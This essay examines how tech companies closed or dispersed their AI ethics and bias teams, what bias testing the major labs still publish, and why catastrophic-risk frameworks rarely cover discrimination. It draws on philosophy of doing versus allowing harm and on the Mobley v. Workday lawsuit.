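A safety team can leave bias to colleagues only if the company employs people to work on it. In 2022 several large technology companies did, in groups with names like "responsible AI" or "ethics and society". By the end of 2023 Twitter had laid off its group, Microsoft had closed one of several, and Meta had closed one and dispersed another. Some of the work continued elsewhere in these companies. OpenAI and Anthropic still test new models for bias, but neither one's safety framework requires it to hold back a model that does badly on those tests. Cost cutting, the rush to release products and, at Twitter, politics explain the closures better than the hiring of safety researchers does.

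### Closures at Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

Of these groups, Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team was the most clearly devoted to bias. Its past work included fixing an algorithm that seemed to favour white faces when it cropped photographs, according to an article carried by Creatori di Futuro. Its head, Rumman Chowdhury, had also launched what Gizmodo called a first-of-its-kind contest for finding algorithmic bias. VentureBeat reported that Twitter laid off the entire team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company.

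Fortune (2023) reported that the staff knew Musk intended to eliminate the team and hurried to publish months of research before he took over. Chowdhury later said, in remarks published by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), that people misunderstood ethics teams as part of "some like, woke liberal agenda" when their work was scientific. Some of that work might have appealed to Musk, such as research on political bias that former employees said could have helped social networks avoid unfairly penalising people for their views.

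Politics probably contributed to the decision, but Musk was cutting much of the company at the time. Duffy, in *‘It’s an especially bad time’*, lists security, public policy and human rights teams among those Twitter eliminated.

Microsoft gave a commercial reason for shrinking its Ethics and Society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020, and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. In a recorded meeting after the reorganisation, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing to get OpenAI's latest models to customers "at a very high speed". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined and said the work was moving into the teams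 that built the products. Microsoft eliminated the team on 6 March 2023.

Some of the work continued at Microsoft after the team closed. Most of the original members had already transferred elsewhere in the company, and Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules. According to Prasashan, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw said that fewer than 10 people lost their jobs in the final closure and that "hundreds" still worked on these issues across the company. In its transparency report for 2024, Microsoft put the number at more than 400, over half of them full time.

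These figures make it hard to argue that Microsoft abandoned responsible AI in 2023. But they don't show how many people tested products for bias, because Microsoft's definition of responsible AI also covers subjects such as privacy and security. The company also lost people from its Ethics and Society team. A former employee told Platformer that when product staff read the official principles and said they didn't know how to apply them, the team showed them how.

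The team had limited influence even before it closed. In 2022 its researchers tested Bing Image Creator, Microsoft's tool for generating images from text, and found that prompts naming an artist and a medium, such as painting, could produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own work. They suggested blocking the names of living artists. Employees said Microsoft launched the product in its test countries without doing so, while the company said it had made other changes in response. The dispute was about artists' livelihoods, so it is only indirect evidence about bias, but a team that couldn't get names blocked might also have been unable to get a model retrained.

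Meta had two relevant groups. Responsible Innovation had about 20 engineers and ethicists who evaluated civil rights and ethics on Facebook and Instagram. Meta dissolved it in September 2022, according to Creatori di Futuro's article. Responsible AI, which started in 2019, looked for problems in Meta's approach to AI, such as training data that wasn't diverse enough, according to Startup Daily's *Not responsible*. Meta split it up in November 2023. Verdict reported that most of its members went to the group building generative AI products and the rest to the division that builds the systems that AI products run on. Meta said it would continue to invest in safe and responsible AI, and that the people it had moved would continue to support this work.

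Twitch, a video streaming company owned by Amazon, cut its ethical AI team in March 2023. A person familiar with the decision said that Twitch had made every team working on an AI product accountable for bias. This gave many more people some responsibility for bias, but left Twitch without a team whose main job was to address it.

There is a reasonable case for moving such staff into product teams. A central group may learn about a model only when it is nearly finished, while someone working alongside the engineers can point out a problem in the training data months earlier. At Meta, the dispersed researchers may well have had more contact with the company's language models than before. Whether they had time to test the models for bias depended on their new managers, whose main job was to release products.

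### Reorganisations at Google and OpenAI

Google has repeatedly moved its responsibility staff instead of ending their work. In 2018 it set up a Responsible Innovation team to apply its AI principles. According to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, the team combined specialists in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice, who worked with product teams to check that results met the company's commitments on fairness and privacy.

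A separate group that researched ethical AI had a more turbulent history. Google fired one of its leading researchers, Timnit Gebru, in 2020 after she published a paper critical of large language models, according to Platformer. Several other leaders then left. Grant and Bass (2021), in *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, reported that the company then put its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak.

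In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible AI teams in Google's research division would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved to the central Trust and Safety department, where Google was spending more on testing. Wired had reported in January that Google was splitting up the Responsible Innovation team and moving most of it to Trust and Safety. Pichai also wrote that Google was standardising launch requirements for AI features.

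The latest move went in the opposite direction. In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility would leave DeepMind in early September for the global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. Some people inside Google feared that the team would lose independence and become less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that they also worried about losing access. If Pichai was right in 2024 that such teams work better near the people who build models, the 2026 move will make the team less effective, even if all 90 people keep their jobs. The fears about cybersecurity also suggest that the team's work covers much more than bias, so probably far fewer than 90 of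 its members work on bias.

At OpenAI, a single trust and safety team originally dealt with harm from products. Its head, Dave Willner, left in July 2023. By December the company had given up looking for a successor and divided the team's work among three groups, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023). Safety Systems would handle the safe release of models. Superalignment, announced that July, would work on AI smarter than people, and Preparedness would assess the dangers of new models.

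Two of the three groups focused mainly on catastrophic risk, so this is the clearest case of a company giving that work more prominence as it reorganised its work on present harms. But Safety Systems remained responsible for released products, and OpenAI published its study of names in ChatGPT the following year. Defenders of specialised safety teams recommend roughly this division of labour.

Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's safety committee, testified in May 2026 that about 200 people at the company worked on safety. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* lists the groups he described, including safety systems, preparedness, alignment and a model policy team, which writes the company's rules for how models should behave. None has bias in its name. Bias testing could belong to safety systems, which runs evaluations, or to alignment, which helps train models to follow human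 values. Outsiders can't tell how many of the 200 work on it.

OpenAI reorganised again that July, moving its safety staff back into the research division. Its head of safety and its ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, both left the company, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI's July system card still contained the names test, so Bakalar's departure doesn't prove that bias testing stopped.

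### What ethics staff could require

A company can employ bias specialists without letting them change anything. Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023) describes a study in which Sanna Ali, a communication researcher, interviewed 25 people at technology companies. Twenty-one worked or had worked on responsible AI, many at more than one company. Ali expected that executives would announce principles without controlling what product teams did about them. Ethics staff would then have to persuade one product team after another to work with them.

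The interviews largely supported this. Some product teams refused to work with the ethics staff, who could not require a review. Others asked for advice so close to a launch that they had time for only a few of the necessary fixes. Some thought that making a product fairer would conflict with goals such as keeping users engaged. When ethics staff asked to delay a launch, the manager in charge sometimes refused.

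Ali found a better arrangement at some companies, where product teams had to complete an impact assessment early on and the ethics team reviewed it. If the product was for a sensitive use, such as deciding on bail, and might treat some groups unfairly, the ethics team stayed involved until it was finished. Ali favours this approach but warns that product teams can turn it into box-ticking, recording the easy steps and skipping the difficult questions.

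The study is small, and most of the people interviewed had a professional interest in giving ethics teams more power. A product manager might say the same proposals were refused because they were weak. The study also covered only companies with at least 6,000 employees, which left out OpenAI and Anthropic, both much smaller at the time. At a small lab, a fairness researcher may know the person who trains the model and be able to get a fix made just by asking. Still, several of the problems Ali found would occur at any company that rewards managers for launching quickly, and competition between AI labs has hardly slowed since 2023.

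These findings also suggest that making everybody accountable for bias, as Twitch reportedly did, is not enough. It gives the job to the product teams, and some product teams in Ali's study had resisted reviews. Some of Ali's interviewees suggested paying bonuses to teams that make a product less biased or cancel one with a serious problem. That incentive could make spreading the work across product teams succeed.

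### The bias tests that remain

Some bias testing at the main labs is now routine. OpenAI still runs a reduced version of its names test on new models.

Anthropic's system cards for its 2025 Claude models report results on a standard test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. The model reads about two people from different groups and answers a question such as which of them committed a crime. Some descriptions don't contain the answer, so a model that picks either person instead of answering that it can't tell may be relying on a stereotype. Anthropic groups these results with its tests of safeguards against harmful use, separate from its much longer alignment assessment. Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro gives scores for content safety, tone and needless refusals. Google counts hate speech as unsafe content, but a model can avoid hate speech and still rate two identical job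 applicants differently.

Political bias received more attention in 2025. In October OpenAI published a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from different political positions, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. In November Anthropic published its own test, with 1,350 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair took opposing sides on the same subject, and a model scored well if it helped equally well with both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

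That July, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of ideological neutrality. The timing suggests that political and commercial pressure influences which kinds of bias a lab measures, although both companies had worked on political bias before the order. A good score on these tests is weak evidence that a model doesn't discriminate. A model could write equally strong essays for and against gun control and still suggest lower salaries for women.

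The published tests show that someone at each lab still does some of the work on bias, but not whether that person can act on a bad result. OpenAI has advertised for a safety programme manager to track safety reviews and lists of risks through each launch, and to make sure that staff monitor, reduce or resolve every risk. Bias could be on such a list, and a senior manager could delay a model because of it. That decision would be a matter of judgement, whereas the labs have written rules for catastrophic risks.

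### Safety frameworks and release decisions

Most frontier labs publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI explained its version in a submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* (2025). Under it, the company must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model with "High" ability in a tracked area, or further develops one with "Critical" ability. Other staff, in the safety systems teams, deal with other risks and harmful content.

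Suppose one of OpenAI's models crosses the "High" threshold for biology and also shows twice as much gender bias as its predecessor. The biology result triggers a rule, so a manager who wants to launch on time has to show that the safeguards are good enough. But somebody has to persuade the manager that the bias result matters, and Ali's interviews suggest that such attempts might often fail.

OpenAI justifies the difference by severity. Its *Preparedness Framework* covers "severe harm", which the company defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says its wider safety work also covers lesser harms, and that it set a high bar so the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

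Hiring bias would be unlikely to reach that bar. If each lost callback costs an applicant $1,000, it would take 200 million lost callbacks to cause $200 billion in damage. At the gap of 2.12 percentage points that Gao and colleagues measured in GPT-3.5-turbo, that would require more than nine billion applications from people with distinctively Black names. Bias in medicine could reach the bar more easily. A model that many hospitals used to decide who needed urgent treatment could gravely injure thousands of people if it consistently underrated one group's symptoms. But OpenAI organises the framework around particular abilities. In August 2026 a spokesperson told TNW that its research leaders covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. A biased hospital model could cause those injuries without being dangerously capable in any of these areas.

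Other companies' frameworks are mostly similar. According to Silva and Oduro, whose count of conference papers showed safety research overtaking ethics, these frameworks focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold that triggers safeguards when a model works worse for one racial group or disadvantages Black users in housing, jobs or criminal justice.

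Silva and Oduro found two exceptions. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also trains models, includes "unlawful discrimination at scale" in its framework and requires an independent AI ethics committee to review serious cases. The framework from Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes. A mandatory review is weaker than an automatic ban on release, since the committee could approve the model. But it solves one of the problems described in Ali's study, because a product team can't avoid the review by ignoring the people who want it. The two examples show that a framework for serious risks can include discrimination without dropping its other subjects.

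The European Union took a middle course in its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination appears only in a longer list of examples, under risks to fundamental rights and other public interests, that companies should consider when they look for further systemic risks. A company therefore has to consider discrimination but can conclude that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk of it, in which case the chapter doesn't require the company to set a threshold.

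A safety lead can defend leaving bias to other teams as specialisation. Frameworks for catastrophic risk have to be short enough to follow, and including every harm could weaken their rules on biological weapons. That is a fair reason to keep bias out of a particular document. But the division of labour works only if the people who handle bias have a comparable procedure of their own, and labs have published little evidence of one.

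### Why the bias teams closed

The dates of the closures don't fit well with the explanation that worry about catastrophe drew money and posts away from present harms. Public concern about extinction from AI rose sharply after OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on 22 March calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. By then Meta had dissolved Responsible Innovation, Twitter had laid off its ethics team and Microsoft had closed Ethics and Society. Of the larger closures, only Meta's break-up of Responsible AI came later, and Meta moved most of those people to generative AI products.

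Microsoft's stated reason was to get OpenAI's models to customers, and Meta's was to have more people working on generative AI. Product development gained in both cases. Executives could have worried about catastrophe before the public did, but neither company gave that as its reason.

The companies were also cutting costs more generally. Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter dismissed dozens of people who worked on AI ethics, out of tens of thousands of layoffs. Meta's cuts in November 2022 covered 13% of its workforce and, according to VentureBeat, included a 50-person research team that worked on machine-learning infrastructure rather than ethics. But because AI ethics was a small profession, the dozens dismissed could still be a large share of it. An even 13% cut would have removed two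 or three people from a team of 20, whereas Twitter and Microsoft removed whole teams. Managers seem to have considered these teams easier to do without.

Catastrophic-risk teams have had similar trouble. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024 and later its AGI Readiness group. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that in early 2026 the company disbanded a seven-person team that promoted its mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, and moved the members to other work. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied disbanding it but didn't dispute that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the change would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development",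 according to CTech.

Montgomery had told Microsoft's ethics staff much the same in 2022. The best argument for such changes, given by TNW, is that a central team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, while staff inside the product teams are close enough to act. But then no single team can be asked why a model was released. If safety hiring had been driving out bias staff, the safety teams should have been secure, and at OpenAI they weren't. Both kinds of team seem vulnerable when a company wants to launch faster or look leaner before selling shares.

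Alignment and bias work may still have competed for resources. A lab with a fixed safety budget may well have hired an alignment researcher when it could have hired a fairness specialist, and that decision would never appear in the news. Musk's case also counts against the idea that concern about one harm from AI naturally extends to others. He signed the open letter about the dangers of powerful AI less than five months after laying off the people who looked for bias in Twitter's algorithms.

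### Public concern and company budgets

In three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of AI catastrophe makes people care less about present harms. They published the results in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits, and then answered questions about different risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, which concerned participants much more throughout.

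Random assignment makes this good evidence about the effect of reading a headline. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, which could change what journalists and politicians discuss without changing how people answer a survey.

Google searches from 2023 are rougher evidence but cover a longer period. Searches for "algorithmic bias" rose after concern about extinction surged that spring. After controlling for general interest in AI, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.2 in searches for algorithmic bias, though the 95% interval ran from slightly below zero to 0.39. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1 and searches for copyright by 0.3. These effects are small and other events could have caused them, but interest in existential risk doesn't appear to have displaced interest in bias.

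Charities also kept funding work on bias. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, roughly four times as much per year. That November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms from AI. Governments also addressed both bias and extreme risks. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, dealt with bias and fraud as well as more extreme risks. The British government's AI Safety Summit focused more on catastrophe. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered related subjects, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. Its organisers said that other international and national processes were better places to deal with bias.

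None of this can establish what happened to budgets inside AI companies. A manager with money for one more post has to choose between catastrophic risk and bias, even if the public can worry about both. A foundation's grant to a campaign group doesn't pay anyone to retrain a lab's model. Finding out whether catastrophic-risk work displaced bias work at a particular lab would require knowing how many people it employed on each, year by year, and which vacancies it left unfilled. OpenAI's figure of 200 safety staff is about the closest information publicly available, and it isn't broken down by type of harm.

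## Harm done by a firm's own product

Effective altruists developed the neglectedness test for people choosing whom to help. A graduate deciding whether to work on malaria or AI safety caused neither problem, so it makes sense to ask where one more person would achieve the most. A company whose chatbot gives women worse career advice than men is in a different position because its own product does the harm. Critics can argue that the company is responsible for that harm no matter how many people elsewhere study bias, just as a factory must stop polluting a river even if dozens of charities clean rivers.

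The reply is an objection to the assumption that an organisation should always send its staff where they do the most good. It would be just as strong if bias researchers outnumbered alignment researchers by a thousand to one, because it doesn't depend on how many people work in each field.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Many people think that doing harm, such as pushing a swimmer's head under water, is much harder to justify than allowing it, such as watching a swimmer drown without throwing a life preserver.

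According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Philippa Foot explained the difference between doing and allowing harm in terms of rights. On her account, negative rights, which are rights against interference, are generally stronger than positive rights, which are rights to aid. She counted a person as doing harm if they start a sequence of events that ends in harm or keep it going when it would have stopped, and as allowing harm if they remove an obstacle that would have stopped the sequence or fail to step in.

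A lab that trains and sells a chatbot starts the sequence of events that ends in bad career advice. A university researcher who could have tested the chatbot but studied something else instead only failed to step in. On Foot's account, the lab therefore needs a much better excuse than the researcher.

Hiring is less clear, because an employer chooses the model, writes its instructions and rejects the applicant. The lab might say it only supplied a tool, but Warren Quinn's version of the distinction makes that defence harder. Quinn held that people do harm when their most direct contribution to it is an action, either their own or that of an object acting for them. He imagined a passenger on a train heading towards drowning people whom the passenger wants to save. Someone is tied to the track ahead. The passenger could stop the train but lets it run on to reach the drowning people. Quinn thought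 this passenger kills the person on the track, even though the passenger does nothing. If the passenger had left the train running for an unrelated reason, and wouldn't have minded somebody else stopping it, Quinn would not have called it a killing.

The example fits some AI companies uncomfortably well. Suppose a lab knows that its model marks down some applicants but keeps selling it unchanged because the revenue pays for research on preventing catastrophe. Like the passenger, the lab is using something that harms some people to try to rescue others.

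A lab may also discover a fault only after release and then decide not to fix it. Philosophers disagree about whether people who let their own earlier act cause harm are doing harm or allowing it. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, describe an argument by Hanna that neither answer is stable. The promising ways of showing that this is worse than merely allowing harm seem to make it as bad as doing harm, and the promising ways of showing that it is less bad than doing harm seem to make it no worse than merely allowing harm. Hanna's puzzle is about people whose own act is causing the harm, so it doesn't apply to outside researchers.

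### The consequentialist answer

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes, reply that a rejected applicant is equally badly off whoever caused the rejection. James Rachels gave the best-known argument for treating doing harm and allowing harm alike. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Rachels thought Jones behaved just as badly as Smith, and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

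The Smith and Jones example is a weak basis for a general rule. Shelly Kagan pointed out that a factor can make no difference in one pair of cases and a large difference in another. Quinn replied that the distinction between doing and allowing harm concerns how strong a justification an act needs. Neither Smith nor Jones has any justification, so the example can't show whether one of them would have needed a stronger justification than the other.

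Jonathan Bennett offered consequentialists a better explanation of why people blame us more for doing harm than for allowing it. The harm we do is usually easy to avoid, while the harm we allow is often hard to prevent. When both are equally easy to avoid, Bennett saw no moral difference.

For a consequentialist, if an engineer at a lab could prevent ten times as much expected harm by working on alignment, moving that engineer to bias work makes the world worse, even though the applicants benefit. But a consequentialist also has to consider who can remove the harm most easily. Only the company can retrain the model, so total harm usually falls fastest when the company corrects its own faults. On this view, the company is responsible only while it has that advantage. Foot and Quinn would hold it responsible even if an outsider could fix the model more easily.

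### Two harms from the same company

Defenders of safety teams have a stronger answer than consequentialism, one that accepts the distinction between doing harm and failing to prevent it. If a lab's own model escaped control or helped someone build a biological weapon, the lab would have contributed to that harm too, so the duty not to do harm also covers catastrophic risk.

Foot discussed a driver whose trolley will run over five people unless the driver steers it towards one. The driver will kill someone either way, and so can choose by comparing the number of deaths. A lab that has to choose between two harms it would itself cause is in a similar position.

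Suppose that harm a firm does counts k times as much as harm it fails to prevent, and that one more alignment worker prevents ten times as much expected harm as one more bias worker. If both harms would come from the firm's own models, k applies to both and cancels out, so alignment work keeps its ten-to-one advantage. If the alignment work only makes other companies' models safer, k applies only to bias, and bias work has the advantage when k is greater than 10. The extra weight on harm a firm does therefore adds most to the case for bias work at a company that sells a flawed product while its safety team studies dangers that other companies might create.

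The trolley comparison also assumes that both outcomes are certain, but the hiring gap has been measured and the catastrophe is a forecast. The driver has to choose between two harms, whereas a lab can pay for both an alignment researcher and a fairness specialist, or delay a release until it has dealt with both problems. A company that says it faces a tragic choice should first show that it can't afford to do both.

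Labs sometimes defend building risky models by saying that less careful competitors would build them anyway. Frances Howard-Snyder's example of a torturer named Franz counts against using this as an excuse. If Franz had stayed home, his colleague Hans would have tortured the same victim in the same way. That doesn't make what Franz did any less wrong. Likewise, a rival's biased model doesn't excuse a lab for its own.

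Giving extra weight to harm one does is difficult because almost any action has unforeseeable effects in the distant future, some of them bad. According to Woollard and colleagues, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that unforeseeable benefits don't balance these out, since doing good has no special weight to match that of doing harm. A lab that counted every remote effect of its models could then never release one. This extra weight is workable only if it is limited to harms a company can reasonably foresee, which include a gap that its own staff could measure in a week.

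### The UN's rule for ranking harms

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) are a widely known standard companies can use to decide which of their own harms to deal with first. They aren't legally binding. Under them, companies should avoid causing or contributing to harm to people's rights, and should try to prevent harm directly linked to their products through business relationships, even where they didn't contribute to it. The second responsibility would cover a lab whose customer uses its model to reject applicants.

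Under Principle 24, companies that can't address all their impacts at once should begin with those that are "most severe or where delayed response would make them irremediable" (Global NAPs, *Guiding Principle 24*). The number of other people working on a problem is not a criterion.

Suppose a lab finds two faults in its chatbot. It puts stereotypes in some of the stories it writes, and it underestimates how serious chest pain is when the patient has a name common in one ethnic group. Under Principle 24, the lab should fix the medical fault first, because a missed heart attack can't be undone. If the number of academics studying medical bias then grew tenfold, that order wouldn't change. But under the ITN test with logarithmic returns, one more worker on medical bias would be worth a tenth as much as before, which could put the stereotypes first.

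The principle does not support ranking bias above catastrophe, because it covers potential impacts as well as actual ones, and extinction is as severe and irreversible as a harm can be. A safety lead could cite it in support of working on loss of control first. But the commentary also says that a business should address all its adverse impacts, and rank them only when it can't address them all at once. The principle therefore allows a company to address lower-ranked harms later, but not to leave them to universities.

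### A duty on the company

A separate fairness group with enough authority could meet the lab's duty, so none of this shows that the safety team should do the bias work. The duty falls mainly on the managers who set budgets and approve releases.

A firm's responsibility for harm done by its own product extends to the safety team in two situations. The first is when the team's own training causes the bias. Gao and colleagues suspected that later stages of training had reversed the racial gap in hiring decisions, and alignment staff often design those stages. If their methods make a model treat two otherwise identical applicants differently, they can't blame someone else's work. The second is when members of the team find a bias while testing for something else. Their specialisation may be a reason to leave the fix to others, but it is hardly a reason not to report the bias.

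The reply has almost no force when applied to the whole field. A foundation that sells no AI doesn't cause discrimination by funding alignment research, and neither does a careers adviser by recommending the field. Both can keep using the neglectedness test, since neither is responsible for a product's harm.

### One rejection in a thousand

Small error rates matter more for a company's own product than elsewhere, because one fault repeats every time someone uses the product. Workday, for example, sells software that employers use to manage staff and recruitment. Citing court filings, Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications using Workday's tools over the period covered by a lawsuit.

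Suppose that in one of every thousand rejections, the software would have advanced the person if they had belonged to another group.

1,100,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,100,000 wrongful rejections

That estimate is probably too high even at the hypothetical rate, since many employers never switched on the features that score applicants. Workday has told the court that 112 of the employers the plaintiffs described had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not. If the same share, about 18%, applied to all applications, the software would have scored roughly 200 million of the rejected ones, and the estimate would fall to 200,000. At an invented cost of $1,000 each, applicants would have lost $200 million.

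A chatbot can reach similar numbers at a much lower rate. If 500 million users each make ten requests a week, and one answer in 100,000 does some harm because of the user's group, the chatbot gives 50,000 harmful answers a week, or 2.6 million a year. If one engineer could halve that rate with a year's work, the correction would prevent 1.3 million harmful answers annually. The same correction at a company with a thousandth of the users would prevent 1,300. The work is about equally hard at both companies, so the value of having an engineer inside the company rises with its number of users, regardless of how many people study bias elsewhere.

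These figures are large but not catastrophic. A loss of $200 million is about a thousandth of the damage that OpenAI's safety framework calls severe. Someone who thinks a lab can measurably reduce the chance of human extinction will still consider that work more important. But on this estimate, a rate of 0.1% is large enough to deserve somebody's time.

### Gemini's pictures of people

Harm to users can also cost the developer money, as Google learned in February 2024. Users of its Gemini chatbot found that it drew people of various races and sexes even when a request called for a specific group, such as America's founding fathers. Google suspended Gemini's images of people that month. It explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people, so that requests for a footballer wouldn't always produce the same kind of person, but had failed to allow for requests where a range was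 plainly wrong.

Google and its shareholders bore the consequences. The company went without the feature for about six months, until it began bringing it back in August 2024, starting with paying subscribers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $90 billion in market value on the first trading day after Google published its explanation, although other news may have contributed to the fall and the shares recovered within a month.

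The suspension ended long ago, but the episode still affects government policy. It matches the first example in President Trump's 2025 order on bias in AI, an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of popes, founding fathers and Vikings.

This was a failure of Google's own bias work, because the company had tried to correct one bias and tested the correction badly. A company could respond by hiring people who know how to test such corrections, or it could stop trying to correct biases, which is cheaper.

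### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform starting in 2017 and got none of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Another job's qualifications allegedly matched those for the contract work he was already doing at the same company. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its software had screened him out because of his race, age and disability.

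Workday argued that anti-discrimination law applies to employers and that it only sold them software. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the main claims proceed. The law's definition of an employer includes an employer's agent, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers handed part of their role to Workday. The law firm Proskauer describes that role as the traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to an interview. The judge dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate. The remaining claims alleged disparate impact, which means that a practice puts a group at a disadvantage whether or not anybody intended it.

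Before ruling, the judge asked the parties whether anybody would be liable under Workday's argument if a vendor knew that its service automatically screened out everyone who attended a historically Black college, but the employers didn't know. Under that argument, the law wouldn't cover the vendor. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes the question.

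The case has grown since then. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for applicants over 40 to join a collective action on age discrimination, and more than 15,000 did. In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies wrongdoing. It says its technology assesses only qualifications and that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups.

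Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request to sue on behalf of nationwide classes. A hearing is set for 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether the software discriminated, so Workday has had to pay for its defence but not for any proven harm. If Mobley is right, the software has been harming applicants since 2017.

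The 2024 ruling may not cover a frontier lab. Workday sold software made for screening applicants, whereas a lab sells a general model that an employer may use for hiring without telling the lab. It would be harder to argue that the employer had delegated its decisions to the lab, although less so if the lab markets a recruitment product. The moral position doesn't depend on whether a court would call the lab an agent, because the applicant loses the interview either way.

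### The order on ideological bias

The US government can punish a developer by refusing to buy its products. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", means giving accurate answers to factual questions and acknowledging uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", means that developers don't deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and didn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the vendor pays to remove the model.

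The implementing rules are milder. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its tests, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies can also choose to ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

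The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying, spent much of 2026 on a standard contract clause for AI. Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies that objected to a draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version took effect on 19 October. It drops the ban on partisan judgements and most mentions of "unbiased AI principles", and asks contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that a model answers factually (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government can still run its own tests for bias and suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a significant change that makes a model's output materially more biased.

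If the government ends a contract for cause, the clause also caps the vendor's share of the removal costs at 25% of the value of the affected order. On a $10 million order the cap is $2.5 million, so if removal cost $4 million, the government would cover the other $1.5 million. The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that formal rulemaking will follow. The Pentagon issued its own contract templates on 20 October, and Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that Pentagon buyers must comply with the White House's directives.

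Vendors usually have to do only paperwork and testing, and the larger penalties are just threats. But a developer that wants federal customers now has a financial reason to employ people who measure some kinds of bias.

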